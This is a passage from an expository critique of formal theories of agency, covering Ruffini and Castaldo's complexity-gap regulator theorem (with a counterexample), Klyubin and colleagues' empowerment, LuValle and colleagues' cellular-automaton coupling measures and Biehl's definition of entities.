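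Fields and Levin give an instrumentalist reply to the charge that such broad usage is wordplay or a category mistake. They argue that categories should change as science progresses, and that placing a system on the spectrum of agency means claiming that tools from the cognitive and behavioural sciences will be useful for studying it. They add that finding cognition everywhere would suggest new systems in which to test the concept, and would not devalue it.

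This is a reasonable defence of experiments on tissues, but not of the claim that everything that persists is an agent. So far, geology and mechanics predict and control rocks better than anything behavioural science has offered, so a rock has no agency on the instrumentalist test. It counts as an agent only because Fields and Levin define the word to cover anything that persists.

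## Ruffini and Castaldo: agents as regulators that compress

Giulio Ruffini, who models brains at the company Neuroelectrics, and his collaborator Francesca Castaldo require an agent to do more than persist. Their "algorithmic agent" has a modelling engine that builds compressed descriptions of the world, an objective function that scores situations, and a planning engine that chooses actions. The parts can be implicit, so a bacterium might have all three in its chemistry. Ruffini and Castaldo call the wider programme Kolmogorov Theory, after Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string.

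### How the definition developed

Ruffini (2007) defined an agent as a partly isolated system that can select and partly control its connections with its surroundings, as an animal does when it turns its head or shuts its eyes. The definition comes from *Information, complexity, brains and reality (Kolmogorov Manifesto)*, a set of notes that he began in 2001 and calls "somewhat chaotic". In them he also described the brain as a device that searches its input for regularities and uses them to compress that input. He judged a model by subtracting its predictions from the data and compressing the difference, which is mostly zeros if the model is good. He treated pleasure and pain as the goals behind all action, but his definition of an agent mentioned neither goals nor models.

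Later work put both into the definition. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2026) describes an algorithmic agent as a system that preserves itself or its kind by learning and running short models of its world, coupled to an objective function and a planner. Ruffini cites several sources for this definition, including *Structured Dynamics in the Algorithmic Agent*, a 2025 paper he wrote with Castaldo and Jakub Vohryzek.

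*Compositional Symmetry as Compression* (Ruffini, 2025) sketches how the modelling part could work. A video of a jointed robot cat contains a huge number of pixel values, but a few joint angles may determine most of them. An agent following the video could therefore use a short program that turns angles into pictures. Ruffini argues that such an agent must share the symmetries of its input. If rotating the cat turns one picture into another, a matching change must turn one possible course of the agent's internal activity into another. He also tentatively proposes a hierarchy in which each level predicts its input, corrects its own estimate and passes on only the remaining error.

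### Patterns, agents and telehomeostasis

The preprint *Pattern, Persist! Algorithmic Information Conservation and the Thermodynamics of Agency* (2026) bases its account of agency on persistence. A pattern persists if its compressed description stays bounded while the world disturbs it. This requires a regulator, in the pattern or its surroundings, that absorbs, cancels or exports the disturbances. The pattern is an agent only if it contains the regulator, and is "telehomeostatic" only if the regulator's objective is the pattern's own persistence.

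The warm water in a heated aquarium is a persistent pattern, but it isn't an agent, because the heater is separate from the water. If we draw the boundary around both the water and the heater, the pattern contains its regulator and becomes an agent. It still isn't telehomeostatic, because the temperature setting serves the fish and their owner. A fish that regulates its own salt balance meets all the conditions. Whether the aquarium is an agent therefore depends on where we draw the boundary, which is the problem that Markov blankets were supposed to solve.

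In *Pattern, Persist*, a shorter essay on the same ideas, Ruffini and Castaldo (2026) explain that an organism's telehomeostatic objective arises through selection, without anyone assigning it. The lineages that survived are those whose objectives kept them alive, so an evolved objective tends to be a stand-in for persistence. They treat agency as a matter of degree and hold that even hurricanes and thermostats have models. They grade these models by how much of the world and of the system's own past the models compress, how wide a range of models the system can move through as a result of experience, and how long the changes last.

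A candle flame ranks surprisingly high on the ladder because it maintains itself, whereas a thermostat maintains only the room. To put the bacterium clearly above the flame, Ruffini and Castaldo have to rely on their grading by learning. A flame keeps no trace of past draughts, but some single-celled organisms retain experience. Ruffini and Castaldo cite slime moulds that stop responding to a stimulus once it has proved harmless.

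### The price of ignoring detail

*Pattern, Persist! Algorithmic Information Conservation and the Thermodynamics of Agency* also argues that regulation requires energy. A thermostat responds to temperature, and a huge number of arrangements of air molecules have the same temperature. The preprint infers that regulating such coarse-grained variables is irreversible, so it must generate at least the minimum heat that Landauer's bound sets for erasing information. This minimum rises with the amount of detail the regulator ignores. An isolated atom persists without ignoring any detail, so it doesn't have to generate any of this heat.

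Suppose a digital thermostat uses 8 bits to record which of 256 equally likely temperatures it measures, then reduces each reading to a 1-bit decision about the heater. If it then overwrites the reading, it loses 7 bits, which at room temperature must release at least 2 × 10⁻²⁰ joules of heat. A 1,000-watt heater uses that much energy in 2 × 10⁻²³ seconds, so the bound has no practical effect on a thermostat's energy use.

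The argument also needs the premise that the regulator reuses its memory, because coarse-graining alone does not erase information. Describing air by its temperature, for example, leaves the molecules' positions unchanged. A device must dissipate energy when it physically discards information, for instance by writing over an old reading. Any regulator that works for a long time with limited memory has to do this, so the conclusion probably holds for thermostats and cells.

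The preprint combines this with a conservation claim about closed, reversible worlds. In such a world, one can compute the state at any time from the initial state, the laws and the elapsed time, so the complexity of the whole can change only by about the length of a description of the laws and the elapsed time. A pattern whose description stays short must therefore cancel disturbances or pass them to its surroundings. This resembles Schrödinger's account of organisms that shed entropy as fast as they produce it, but it applies to a single history and requires no probabilities.

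### Must a good regulator be a model?

The step from persistence to agency depends on the claim that regulators contain models, which Ruffini and Castaldo call a theorem rather than a metaphor. Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby made the original version of this claim in 1970, that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it.

In their set-up, the state of a system and the response of a regulator together determine an outcome. The best regulator is the one that gives the outcome the lowest entropy. Entropy falls when probability moves from a less likely outcome to a more likely one. So if a regulator's responses to one state sometimes lead to a likely outcome and sometimes to a less likely one, dropping the responses that lead to the less likely one lowers the entropy. Under the best regulator, each state therefore leads to a single outcome. If several responses would produce that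 outcome, the simplest regulator always uses the same one. Its response is then a function of the system's state, and this function is the "model".

Ruffini reports that critics find the definitions of "model" and "good" too loose and say that the proof does not clearly establish the famous claim. He cites a 2016 critique by the mathematical physicist John Baez. For example, suppose a heater has jammed at full power and keeps a greenhouse at a constant 40 °C. The outcome has zero entropy, so the heater is a perfect regulator. Its response is also a constant function of the greenhouse's state, so the heater counts as a "model" of the greenhouse even though it contains no information about it.

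In the mid-1970s, Bruce Francis and W. Murray Wonham developed a more rigorous result in control engineering, the internal model principle. For linear systems, a controller that perfectly and robustly cancels a class of disturbances must contain a copy of the process that generates them. To cancel constant disturbances, for example, it needs an integrator, a component that adds up past errors. A simple on–off thermostat has no integrator, and the room temperature cycles around the setting instead of settling on it. The principle implies little about regulators that are good but imperfect, and there is no equally general version for nonlinear systems.

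### The complexity gap

Ruffini wants a result that covers imperfect and nonlinear regulators and needs only one run of the system. He treats the world W and the regulator R as deterministic programs that exchange signals for a fixed number of steps. Let x be the world's output with the regulator connected, and y its output when all the regulator's signals are zero. The complexity gap is

Δ = K(y) − K(x)

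where K is Kolmogorov complexity. R is a "good algorithmic regulator" if Δ is positive, that is, if connecting it makes the output easier to describe.

Suppose that hourly temperatures in a room have a standard deviation of 4 degrees with the heater off and 0.5 degrees under a thermostat. If the readings are independent, Gaussian and recorded at a fixed fine resolution, each halving of the standard deviation reduces the average number of bits needed to encode a reading by 1. The thermostat then saves 3 bits an hour, or 26,280 bits a year.

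Ruffini defines model content as mutual algorithmic information, the number of bits we save by describing the world and the regulator together:

M(W:R) = K(W) + K(R) − K(W,R)

R contains a model of W if their mutual algorithmic information is positive, apart from small logarithmic corrections. R need not contain a working replica of W. For example, a thermostat's program and the shortest description of the house could share about 40 bits just by both containing the same 40-bit number for how quickly the room warms up.

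The theorem connects Δ to M. Imagine choosing programs by tossing a coin for every bit, so that a program of n bits has prior probability 2⁻ⁿ. A pair (W,R) then has a prior probability of about 2^(−K(W,R)). The total probability of all programs that print x is about 2^(−K(x)), by a standard result called the coding theorem. Dividing one by the other gives the posterior probability of a pair that prints x, up to a constant factor:

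P(W,R | x) ≈ 2^(K(x) − K(W,R))

Ruffini substitutes K(W) + K(R) − M for K(W,R). He then uses the unregulated run. Anyone who has the world's program can compute y by setting the regulator's signals to zero, so K(W) must be at least K(y), less a constant. This gives

P(W,R | x) ≤ C × 2^(M − Δ − K(R)) ≤ C × 2^(M − Δ)

where C is a constant. If the gap is 20 bits and the pair shares 5, for example, the pair's probability is at most C × 2⁻¹⁵.

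The argument so far concerns one pair at a time. Ruffini then concludes that the total probability of all pairs whose shared information is at least k bits below Δ is at most a constant times 2⁻ᵏ. If that were right, a large Δ would be overwhelming evidence that the regulator contained a large model.

### An off switch with nothing to model

An invented example, not taken from Ruffini, suggests that this conclusion is wrong. A world contains 1,000 random bits. It prints them unless its input is 1, in which case it prints 1,000 zeros. The regulator always sends 1. The gap is about 1,000 bits, but the regulator is a trivial program, so it can share almost no information with the world.

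The bound on single pairs holds here. It gives this pair a probability of at most about 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, which is reasonable because the random bits could have been anything. But there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such worlds, one for each string. If the instructions for the switch and the regulator take 50 bits, each pair has a prior probability of about 2⁻¹⁰⁵⁰, and together they have a probability of about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ × 2⁻¹⁰⁵⁰ = 2⁻⁵⁰. Seeing a row of zeros cannot lower this total, since every one of these pairs produces it. Nearly all of them fall more than 900 bits short of the gap, and Ruffini's conclusion would give all pairs that fall this far short a combined probability of at most a constant times 2⁻⁹⁰⁰. That conclusion does not follow from the bound on single pairs, because many very unlikely pairs can have a much larger probability together.

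A large constant does not make the conclusion true, because the constant must not depend on the length of the output. With a million random bits instead of 1,000, the family still has a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰, while the supposed limit shrinks to a constant times 2^(−999,000). The family also contradicts Ruffini's related claim that the total probability of joint programs more than k bits longer than K(x) falls geometrically with k.

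A probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ is tiny, but most of the remaining probability belongs to worlds that print zeros with or without a regulator, and the unregulated run rules these out. It is fairer to compare the off switch with other regulators of noisy worlds. Suppose a different regulator stores a copy of the 1,000 bits and cancels them one by one. It shares about 1,000 bits with its world, and a joint description needs to contain the string only once. If the instructions for this arrangement take 60 bits, the family of such pairs has a probability of 2⁻⁶⁰, which makes the off switch about a thousand times as likely. A larger gap would not change these odds, because they depend only on the length of the instructions.

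The bound seems to favour the copying regulator because Ruffini drops the factor 2^(−K(R)) to keep attention on M and Δ. A regulator cannot share more bits with the world than it contains, so M is at most K(R), up to a constant. If we keep the factor, it cancels any gain from shared information, and every pair has a probability of at most about 2^(−Δ).

Another problem is that Ruffini conditions the probability on the regulated output alone and uses the unregulated run only to show that the world must be complex. If we condition on both outputs, the probability of a particular world and regulator becomes about 2^(K(x,y) − K(W,R)). For the off switch, K(x,y) is about 1,000 and K(W,R) is about 1,050, so the pair has a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰ and the penalty for the gap disappears.

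The first version of *The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) conditions on the regulated output alone and moves directly from the bound for a single pair to the claim about all pairs. The journal version of February 2026 does the same.

The same problem arises with the thermostat, which is a less contrived example. If its program is 1,000 bits long, it can share at most 1,000 bits with its world, yet its gap after a year is 26,280 bits and keeps growing. Ruffini's conclusion implies that such a thermostat is practically impossible. But the thermostat does not need to store the year's weather, because its sensor supplies the relevant information hour by hour.

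Part of the result still holds. Among pairs with fixed separate complexities K(W) and K(R), each additional bit of shared information doubles the posterior probability. Some worlds also require a regulator to contain a model. Suppose a world flips the regulator's signals according to a hidden list of 1,000 random bits, has no off switch, and reveals no bit before the regulator must respond to it. A regulator that keeps the output at zero throughout must then have the list in its program. So we can infer a model from success only if we know that the regulator had no easier way to simplify the output and no sensor that revealed the right response in time.

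### As if it had an objective and a planner

Ruffini next proves that the regulated output x is about 2^Δ times as probable as y under the coin-tossing prior, where Δ is the gap between them. He concludes that the regulator behaves as if it were trying to maximise Δ. Any deterministic regulator is also a rule that maps the history of its signals so far to its next action, and he treats this rule as the planner. With the shared information as the model and Δ as the objective, the regulator has all three parts of an algorithmic agent.

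Ruffini calls the planner a representation and does not claim that the regulator calculates K or has a separate planning module. He describes the planner's existence as tautological. The planner therefore can't be used to tell agents apart, because the regulator that always sends 1 also has a planner.

The as-if objective has more content, but a positive gap shows only that the regulator did better than no regulator. We would expect something that maximises Δ to come close to the best it could do, and a positive gap doesn't show that. The objective also doesn't identify what a system is aiming for. A room at a constant 20 °C and one at a constant 25 °C have almost equally short descriptions. Measuring the error from a 20 °C target doesn't help much, because a constant error of 5 degrees compresses about as well as a constant error of zero. Ruffini says that Conant and Ashby's criterion can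 reward trivially predictable outcomes, but his own seems to have the same weakness.

He does suggest ways to find more specific objectives. One is to check whether a system's choices are consistent across many episodes. If the choices show that it strictly prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no fixed ranking can explain them. If they pass a suitable consistency test, economists can construct a utility function that fits them. Another method, inverse reinforcement learning, looks for a reward that would make the observed behaviour close to optimal. These methods could distinguish a system that aims for 20 °C from one that aims for 25 °C, but most of the evidence would then come from the choices rather than the complexity gap.

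### Estimating the gap

Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, but compressing both outputs with the same software and subtracting the file sizes gives an estimate of the gap. Ruffini suggests using a standard compressor such as gzip, a neural network trained to compress, or the block decomposition method, which cuts the data into small blocks and looks up an estimated complexity for each. He advises repeating both runs, using the same discretisation throughout, and comparing the regulator with a randomised one.

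The size of a compressed file is an upper limit on complexity, but the difference between two upper limits can be larger or smaller than the true gap. Suppose the unregulated world prints the first million binary digits of π. A short program can compute them, so their complexity is at most a few thousand bits, but gzip could not shorten them and would need about a million bits. A regulator that replaced them with zeros would appear to have a gap of about a million bits, hundreds of times the true figure. This matters especially for Ruffini's theory because he assumes deterministic worlds, and very simple deterministic programs can produce output that looks random.

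The block decomposition method can detect some regularities that gzip misses, but it generally gives a positive value even to an array of zeros, as LuValle, Uthamacumaran and Zenil (2026) point out in *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation*. They therefore subtract the value for an all-zero array of the same shape. Reproducing a result exactly also requires knowing the block size, how the blocks were laid out, how any remainder was handled, and which table of complexities the software used. Ruffini acknowledges that the errors can be sizeable for short recordings.

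Even with better compression, we would still have to decide what counts as "unregulated". Ruffini sets the regulator's signals to zero, but zero is only a label. In the off-switch world, suppose that 1 stands for a high voltage and 0 for a low one. If we swap the labels and change nothing physical, the regulator now always sends 0. The null regulator also always sends 0, so the gap drops from about 1,000 bits to zero.

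Real devices require a similar choice of baseline. For a thermostat, Ruffini mentions both a heater that is off and a heater that runs for a fixed share of the time. If the fixed schedule in the earlier example gave a standard deviation of 2 degrees instead of 4, the thermostat's yearly gap would be 17,520 bits instead of 26,280. Neither baseline is wrong, but comparison with the heater off measures what heating and control achieve together, while comparison with the fixed schedule measures roughly what control adds. Comparing a thermostat with a bacterium would require equivalent baselines, and it is unclear what would make them equivalent.

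### Looking for agents in the Game of Life

The theory requires a boundary between regulator and world before anything can be measured. Ruffini proposes trying many candidate boundaries and identifying agents as the subsystems with the largest gap. One setting for this is the Game of Life, the mathematician John Conway's grid of live and dead cells. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are.

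*When Patterns Persist* (2026), a working paper by Ruffini and Klaus, applies Ruffini's approach to this grid. Klaus is an AI agent that the Barcelona Computational Foundation credits as an author. LuValle and colleagues say the paper examines how organised patterns persist, regulate and disappear. They consider it closely related to their own work, which focuses on how changes to one part of a system affect another.

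Two familiar Life patterns show what a search for the largest gap would tend to find. A block, a square of four live cells, stays the same forever if undisturbed. If we delete any one of its cells, the other three restore it in a single step. But if we add a live cell alongside one of its edges, the block disappears within four steps. Although the block persists and can repair one kind of damage, it has no positive gap, because an empty grid is at least as easy to describe as one containing only the block.

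An "eater" is a pattern of seven live cells that can destroy gliders, small patterns that travel diagonally, and then recover its own shape. Suppose 1,000 well-spaced gliders each arrive or not at random, and we record what gets past the eater. Without the eater, the record would have a complexity of about 1,000 bits, but the eater destroys every glider that arrives, so the record is all zeros. The eater therefore has a gap of about 1,000 bits, although its seven cells contain no information about when gliders will come. Its shape suits gliders on a particular path, so one could say that it has a very small model of them.

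The eater is a physical version of the off switch, and the method would rank it far above the block. This is arguably better than counting everything that persists, since the eater at least does something to its surroundings. But the gap would vanish if we recorded the region in front of the eater, where the gliders have not yet reached it. A search over boundaries therefore also needs a rule for choosing which output to record.

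### Alignment as a distribution of objectives

Ruffini and Castaldo also apply their theory to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. They contrast their approach with that of the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warns in *Human Compatible* that people may build a powerful optimiser and give it the wrong objective. They reply that no evolved agent ever had its objective specified. Evolution kept the objectives that worked in a given environment, and the agents in a stable system rarely share the same one. Predators and prey have different objectives, as do a cell and the body it belongs to, yet the larger pattern persists.

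They conclude that alignment means designing the environment that selects objectives. *Pattern, Persist! Algorithmic Information Conservation and the Thermodynamics of Agency* describes alignment as a problem of distributing objectives, in which people should design local objectives and their constraints so that the whole persists. A company works a little like this, with sales staff who try to win orders and safety inspectors who try to prevent accidents. It may do better than if everyone pursued a single target.

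This is a useful reminder that the effect of an objective depends on what the surrounding agents do. Two programs with sensible objectives can still do damage together, and examining each reward separately would not reveal it. But the proposal still requires us to specify what we want. Someone has to decide which larger pattern should persist, and Ruffini and Castaldo do so when they say it should include us. A designer who builds an environment to select for that pattern also has to define success, and can get it wrong just as the designer of a reward can. Ruffini and Castaldo accept that Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target, still applies. They say that it moves from the design of objectives to errors in the agents' models, and that this is arguably an easier problem, but they do not explain why it would be easier.

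Persistence is also a weak standard for judging how the parts of a system fare. A population of wolves and deer can be stable for centuries while wolves eat a large share of the deer, and a body stays healthy partly by killing its own cells. A society of people and machines could last a long time on terms that most people would reject. The complexity gap cannot provide a better standard, because a uniform, lifeless world is much easier to compress than a thriving one.

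## Measuring what a system can sense and affect

The complexity gap scores a regulator by its effect on one output of its world. Another approach is to measure directly how much a system can change its surroundings and how much of that change it can sense. In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed such a measure, which they called empowerment, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*. They wanted a quantity that could guide any creature when it has no particular task. Money, status among chimpanzees and the number of legal moves in the board game Othello all seemed to them to be special cases, because each gives its owner more options.

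### Counting options

Empowerment treats an agent's actions as a message and its later sensor reading as the signal that arrives. It is the capacity of this channel, meaning the largest mutual information that any choice of action probabilities can produce:

E = max over p(a) of I(A; S)

Here A is a sequence of n actions and S is the sensor reading after the last one. The bacterium's sugar receptor illustrates the maximum. It carried 0.41 bits when one patch in four was rich, and would carry 0.53 bits if an experimenter made half the patches rich. No other mixture would give more, so the receptor's capacity is 0.53 bits.

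In a world without noise, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different sensor readings the agent can produce. Klyubin and colleagues placed an agent on an infinite grid, where it could step in four directions or stay put, and gave it a sensor for its own position. In one step it can reach 5 cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. In two steps it has 25 possible action sequences, but many end in the same cell, so it can reach only 13 cells and its empowerment is 3.70 bits.

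They then added a box. Suppose the box is in the next cell to the east and the agent has two steps:

| Box | Outcomes the agent can tell apart | Empowerment (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Cannot move | 11 | 3.46 |
| Can be pushed, but the agent cannot sense it | 13 | 3.70 |
| Can be pushed, and the agent can sense it | 16 | 4.00 |

A fixed box puts two cells out of reach. A box the agent can push but not sense makes no difference, because the agent moves as if the grid were empty. Sensing the box adds three outcomes. For example, the agent can end where it started with the box either moved or not. With five steps, Klyubin and colleagues found 5.93 bits on the empty grid and up to 7.79 bits near a box the agent could push and sense.

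An action's effects count toward an agent's empowerment only if they return to the agent's own sensors. In *Empowerment*, a second paper from 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv give the example of a neurosurgeon who notices that a patient can make a particular neuron fire. If the patient never perceives the result, even indirectly, this ability adds nothing to the patient's empowerment.

### What an agent could do, thinks it could do and will do

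An agent may be wrong about its options. In their review *Empowerment*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) distinguish an agent's actual empowerment, which depends on its body and world, from the agent's estimate of it, which depends on its model of the world. For example, a prisoner who wrongly believes his cell door is locked has more empowerment than he thinks.

Missing information can matter as much as false information. Suppose pressing a switch up turns a lamp on and pressing it down turns it off, but on a random half of days the effects are reversed. Someone who knows which kind of day it is has 1 bit of control over the lamp. For someone who doesn't know, either press lights the lamp half the time, so a single press gives no control. Salge and colleagues call the first amount of control context-dependent empowerment and the second context-free empowerment. They report that the average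 of the first over contexts is never lower than the second.

Neither version predicts what the agent will do. *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (2018) points out that the action probabilities that achieve the maximum may include many sequences with bad outcomes. Being able to set off the fire alarm in a theatre adds to a person's empowerment even if they would never do it.

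A designer who wants empowerment to drive behaviour has to add a rule for choosing actions. In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022), for example, a simulated agent calculates the empowerment of every state it could enter next and moves to the one with the highest value. Unlike an agent with an ordinary goal, this agent will not seek out a desired state that has low empowerment, as Salge and colleagues acknowledge. A tired person will go to a small dark bedroom even though empowerment is low there.

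### Which sensor, and how many steps?

In a maze of 100 cells, Klyubin and colleagues found that five-step empowerment ranged from 3.46 to 5.52 bits, or from 11 to 46 reachable cells. Cells with high empowerment tended to have short paths to the rest of the maze. But Salge and colleagues note that an agent with 100 steps could reach every cell from every other, so all positions would score 6.64 bits. A sensor that recorded all the agent's past actions would also make the scores equal, because every sequence of actions would produce a different reading. They call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", since beings that know and control everything have no reason to prefer one place to another.

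The recording sensor raises a further problem for using empowerment to measure agency. A keypad with ten digits, connected only to its own display, gives its user 3.3 bits of empowerment for every digit that stays on the screen, even though the user influences nothing beyond the keypad.

Modellers therefore have to decide which readings count. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes this choice explicit with a matrix that selects the relevant parts of the future state. It also adds noise to the sensor, because the capacity could otherwise be infinite in a continuous world. The calculated capacity then depends partly on how much noise the modeller adds. Long horizons also require a lot of computation, because an agent with five actions has nearly ten million possible sequences of ten steps.

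Empowerment does not clearly rank a bacterium above a thermostat. If a thermostat can switch its heater on or off for an hour, and its sensor reliably registers the difference, its empowerment is 1 bit. Now suppose a bacterium swimming up a sugar gradient senses rising sugar nine times in ten if it keeps running, and five times in ten if it tumbles. Its empowerment is only 0.15 bits. These numbers are invented and other time spans would change them, but nothing in the definition favours the bacterium.

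Empowerment also covers only one direction of influence, from the agent to its surroundings. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) defines an agent's plasticity as how far its surroundings can shape its outputs, and proves that this equals the surroundings' empowerment over the agent. It also proves that an agent's plasticity and empowerment can be in tension, and speculates that a system with inputs and outputs is an agent if and only if both are above zero. This would include the thermostat but exclude a lighthouse that flashes the same way whatever happens around it.

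### Correlation and influence

Mutual information is symmetric, so it cannot show which of two things affects the other, or whether either does. Suppose two street lamps share a timer that keeps them on for half of each day. Seeing one lamp tells you whether the other is on, so the two share 1 bit of mutual information. But if an engineer tosses a coin to decide whether to switch the first lamp on or off by hand, the second lamp does not respond, and its state shares no information with the coin toss.

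An experimenter can measure an action's influence on a sensor reading by intervening to set the action. This gives p(s | do(a)), the probability of a reading when the experimenter sets the action, instead of p(s | a), its probability when the action happens to occur. Empowerment uses p(s | do(a)). According to Salge and colleagues, one can calculate it from passive recordings only after ruling out common causes of the action and the reading, and any influence of the reading on the action. That is hard with animals, whose actions constantly respond to what they sense.

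Intervening on one thing at a time can also mislead. Many staircases have a light with one switch at the top and another at the bottom. If someone sets the top switch at random, the position of the bottom switch alone gives no information about whether the light is on, although the two positions together determine it. LuValle and colleagues use an example with the same structure to show that measuring the influence of each variable separately can miss their joint influence.

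### Two thousand pairs of rules

LuValle and colleagues also measured influence in both directions across a boundary. They used elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells that are each 0 or 1. At every update, one of 256 possible rules sets a cell's new value from its own value and those of its two neighbours. They joined 210 cells into a ring, with ten inner cells following one rule and the other 200 following another. After 64 updates, they flipped a single cell and compared the next 32 updates with those of an undisturbed run.

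The information is simple to calculate here because the rules are deterministic. If a fair coin toss decides whether to flip the cell, the toss shares exactly 1 bit with each later cell that the flip would change and no information with any other. If the flip changes fifty cells, together they still carry only 1 bit about the toss, because all fifty reflect the same toss.

They defined three basic measures, each between 0 and 1:

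- Outward influence, X, is the average share of outer cells that change after a flip inside. It counts only the places and times that a change could have reached by travelling one cell per update.
- Inward influence, Y, is the corresponding share of inner cells that change after a flip just outside the boundary.
- Internal retention, S, is the share of inner cells that still differ in the later half of the run after a flip inside. For this test, they forced the outer cells to follow their undisturbed course, so that the change could not leave and come back.

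They then combined these into coupling, C = S(X + Y), which can be at most 2, and directional influence, D = S(X − Y).

They tested 2,000 of the 65,536 possible ordered pairs of rules, with 16 random starting states for each. Coupling was positive in 1,625 pairs and zero in 375, with a mean of only 0.023. Influence was mainly outward in 725 pairs (36.25%) and mainly inward in 900 (45%). These proportions may partly reflect the geometry, since the inner region was much smaller than the outer one.

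Three simple rules show what the scores leave out. Under the first, each cell keeps its value, so the system retains a flip perfectly but passes nothing across the boundary, and its coupling is zero. Under the second, every value moves along the ring, so a flip crosses the boundary but leaves no trace inside, and coupling is again zero. The third gives a coupling of 0.12, more than five times the average for the 2,000 pairs, although the system has no task.

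Retention also differs from self-maintenance, because a system that repairs damage will erase a flip. For example, the square block in the Game of Life restores a deleted cell in one step, so it would retain nothing of that disturbance.

A measure based on compression, such as the complexity gap, can also change a lot while causal influence stays nearly constant. In one pair, the compressed record of the inner cells shrank by more than three-quarters between the start and update 512, but coupling fell only from 0.076 to 0.073.

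### What successful regulation needs

None of these automata has anything to regulate, so LuValle and colleagues also analysed an explicit task. The environment sets a challenge W, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A sensor produces an internal state M, M determines an action Q, and Q produces a response R. Noise may affect each link. The controller succeeds if R equals W.

Suppose it fails with probability ε, which is less than one half. Their theorem states that each of the three links must carry at least

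b = 1 − h(ε)

bits, where h(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. The proof combines two standard results. A response that matches the challenge with error rate ε leaves at most h(ε) bits of uncertainty about it, so challenge and response share at least 1 − h(ε) bits. Later links in a chain cannot restore information that an earlier one lost, so every link must carry at least that much. A controller that succeeds 90% of the time, for example, needs at least 0.53 bits in each link.

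This claim is more modest than Ruffini's and better supported. It requires that information flow through the controller, but not that the controller store a model.

The theorem applies only when the challenge is unpredictable, it has no other route to the response, and no single response works for every challenge. The theorem does not cover the jammed heater that kept a greenhouse at 40 °C, because one constant response was always enough. LuValle and colleagues say it does not cover dormancy or passive protection either, so a spore with a tough coat may survive without sensing anything. They also warn that the information in these links is a different quantity from the scores in the automata, so a positive coupling in the automata is not a sign of successful regulation.

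### Same information, opposite results

According to the theorem, regulation needs information, but information is not enough for regulation. LuValle and colleagues compared two controllers with the same error rates, 10% in the sensor, 5% in the internal link and 10% in the actuator. The corrective controller passes on what it senses, while the inverting controller reverses the action, sending 1 when it should send 0.

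Both have 0.531 bits in the sensor link, 0.714 in the internal link and 0.531 in the actuator link. Their coupling is therefore 0.714 × (0.531 + 0.531), or 0.758 (0.7579 before rounding), and their directional influence is zero. The corrective controller succeeds when an even number of the three links make errors, which happens with probability

(1 + 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8)/2 = 0.788

The inverting controller succeeds only when an odd number do, with probability 0.212. In simulations of 100,000 trials each, the inverting controller succeeded 21.2% of the time and the other controller 78.8%. A third controller, which chose its actions at random, had zero coupling and succeeded 50.1% of the time. So the inverting controller did much worse than the random one, even though it used far more information.

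No formula based on these scores, whatever its weights or threshold, can separate the corrective controller from the inverting one, because the two have identical scores. Mutual information depends on how well one variable distinguishes the values of another, and swapping the labels of those values doesn't change it. A thermostat wired to heat the room when it is already too warm could therefore have the same information profile as one wired correctly.

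Empowerment has the same property, because reversing an agent's controls does not change how many outcomes it can produce. This makes sense for a measure of potential, since someone whose steering wheel works backwards can still learn to use it. But it also means high empowerment need not be useful. Klyubin and colleagues describe an agent that lives in complete darkness and can produce a flash that its own eyes detect. Selection for empowerment would preserve both the eyes and the flash, whether or not they served any purpose.

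To tell the controllers apart, we need a standard of success defined separately from the information. LuValle and colleagues propose choosing an outcome V, such as survival over a fixed period, and comparing its average with a channel intact and with that channel disrupted:

ΔV = average V with the channel intact − average V with it disrupted

If V is the success rate in the binary task, replacing each controller's action with a coin toss brings V to 50% for both. ΔV is then +0.288 for the corrective controller and −0.288 for the inverting one. In an organism, the experimenter would also have to check that the disruption did not harm it in another way, such as by cutting off its food. Semantic information is a measure that makes a similar comparison but uses continued existence as the standard. Both results depend on what the analyst counts as success.

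### Finding the boundary

LuValle and colleagues chose the boundary between inner and outer cells themselves, and the size of the inner region affected the results. With one pair of rules, influence was mainly inward when there were six inner cells and mainly outward when there were twenty. Enlarging the region also changed which cells followed which rule, so the comparison does not show what would happen if an observer redrew the boundary around an unchanged system. They suggest testing this by repeating the measurements for several plausible boundaries. Even if the results agreed, that would not be enough to identify an individual, because an inert system would be unresponsive under every boundary.

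Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, tries to find boundaries from the probabilities of a system's states. He starts from the view that agents are entities that act, perceive and pursue goals, and offers formal definitions of entities, actions and perceptions. An entity, on his proposal, is a pattern in space and time in which every part makes every other part more probable. If we split a pattern x into parts x₁, x₂ and so on, we can measure how well the parts support one another by

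log₂ [p(x) / (p(x₁) × p(x₂) × ...)]

Biehl calls this *specific local integration*. He calculates it for every way of splitting the pattern and calls the lowest value *complete local integration*. If that value is positive, the pattern is an entity.

For example, suppose we toss two coins, leave them on a table and look at them three times. The left coin shows heads all three times with probability 1/2. If we separate the first look from the other two, each part also has probability 1/2, so the measure is log₂(0.5/0.25), or 1 bit. Separating all three looks gives 2 bits. The minimum over all splits is 1 bit, so the coin's history is an entity. Both coins show heads throughout with probability 1/4. If we separate the left coin from the right, the measure is log₂(0.25/0.25), or zero. The two coins are therefore not a single entity, and we did not have to specify the boundary between them.

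Using whole histories avoids the need to match objects found at one moment with objects found at the next, which can be ambiguous. When two gliders collide in the Game of Life, it may be unclear which resulting pattern, if any, continues which glider. Biehl argues that Friston's 2013 version of the Markov blanket has this problem too. A glider also moves across the grid, so no fixed set of cells can represent it. Biehl considers the usual model of an agent's perception and action too restrictive because it assigns the agent a fixed set of variables. His definitions of action and perception apply to patterns that move, and they reduce to the usual ones when the variables are fixed.

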